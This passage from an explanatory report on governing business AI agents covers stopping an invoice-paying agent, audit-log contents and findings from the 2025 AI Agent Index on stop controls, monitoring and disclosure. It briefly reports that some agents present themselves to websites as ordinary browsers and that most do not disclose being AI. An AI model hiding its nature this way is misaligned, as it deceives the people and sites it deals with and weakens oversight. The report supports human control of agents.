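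The company then has to deal with unfinished work. Suppose the agent had 40 invoices to pay when the clerk stopped it. The bank had confirmed 22 payments, the agent hadn't started on 15, and it had sent 3 without receiving a reply. Clerks can pay the 15 themselves. They should check the 22 for other errors and ask the bank to recall any that look wrong. Resending the 3 may pay the suppliers twice, but ignoring them may leave the suppliers unpaid, so a clerk should first look up each one at the bank. If every invoice has its own payment reference and the checkpoint accepts each reference only once, nobody can pay an invoice twice by accident.

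All this assumes that the clerks still know how to do the work. IMDA warns that people may lose basic skills once agents take over, and may then be unable to run a critical process when the agents fail. The company could have its clerks process one day's invoices by hand every quarter.

Stopping an agent is harder when its work involves other organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, distinguishes between systems that one organisation governs, systems that several share under agreed rules, and open environments that nobody governs. A company can stop every agent only in the first kind of system. If its purchasing agent has already placed an order with a supplier's agent, revoking the purchasing agent's credentials doesn't cancel the order. The two companies need to have agreed beforehand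 on whom to contact and how to cancel.

When an agent is retired for good, the Forum recommends revoking all of its authority, turning off any automatic triggers and handing its tasks to a named person or a successor. Otherwise a supplier waiting for the agent to answer a query may never hear back.

### What the log must hold

An auditor, insurer or court may want to know how a payment came about long after the people involved have forgotten it. The World Economic Forum expects companies to be able to reconstruct which sources and tools the agent used, which checkpoint applied, who approved the decision and what followed. When no one approved the payment itself, the log has to lead to the people who approved the agent's authority to make it. For the $1,800 payment at 2 a.m., the log should answer these questions:

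| Question | What the log holds |
| --- | --- |
| Which agent acted, and for whom? | Its name, copy and run number, its owner, and the capacity in which it acted |
| What software was running? | The versions of the model, prompt and tools |
| What authority did it have? | The token's limits, and the profile in force with its signatures |
| What information did it use? | The invoice, purchase order, supplier record and warehouse record as they stood at 2 a.m. |
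| What did it do? | Every tool call and reply, in order, with times |
| Why did the payment go through? | Each rule the checkpoint applied, the figures it compared and the result |
| What happened next? | The bank's confirmation, the ledger entry, and any complaint or refund |

Someone may correct the warehouse record the next morning, and without a copy of the 2 a.m. version, an auditor can't tell whether the agent misread the record or the record was wrong. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends logging the model version with every decision. The agent's written reasoning is also worth keeping, but only as a clue.

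IMDA recommends making it impossible to delete records of failures, so the engineers who run the agent shouldn't be able to alter the log either. The log also contains bank details and private emails, so the company should limit who can read it and decide how long to keep it.

A simple test is to ask someone from another department to pick an ordinary payment and explain it using only the log. If they have to ask an engineer which prompt was live when the payment was made, the log is incomplete.

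### How far practice matches the guidance

Surveys of companies show more about how many use agents than about how they control them. The consultancy McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI, surveyed 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, and 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. The figure doesn't show how many of these companies review their agents' permissions or have practised stopping an agent.

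*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides better independent evidence about the products. It examines 30 prominent agents, using public documents and correspondence with developers. The researchers come mostly from universities, and MATS, a research training programme, funded the work. The Index describes the products as they were on 31 December 2025.

| What the developer documents | Agents, out of 30 |
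| --- | --- |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed records of its actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Stable identifiers that let websites recognise it | 7 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |
| Cryptographic signatures on its web requests | 1 |

Four agents ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop all of its agents at once, so pausing one on suspicion means stopping the others too. Staufer and colleagues found no usage monitoring for 12 of the 30 agents beyond, at most, a notice when the user reached a limit.

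Identification was even weaker. For 21 agents, developers documented no default practice of telling people they were dealing with an AI. Six agents explicitly presented themselves to websites as ordinary browsers. Only ChatGPT agent signed its requests, so websites had no comparable way to verify the other 29.

Developers also publish little about how safely their agents behave. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model. A company can't use a model's safety report to set the invoice agent's limit, because the report doesn't cover the agent's tools, memory or permissions.

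These figures probably make the products look somewhat worse than they are. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, so a product may have a stop button that isn't described in its public documents, and developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. Some products will also have changed since the end of 2025. But a documented stop button may not work well, and the Index doesn't cover agents that companies build for themselves.

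A company choosing an agent can settle much of this by asking the supplier for a demonstration. The supplier should be able to stop one agent while the others keep running, export the full log of a single action, show which model version produced that action, and state how much notice it gives before changing the version.
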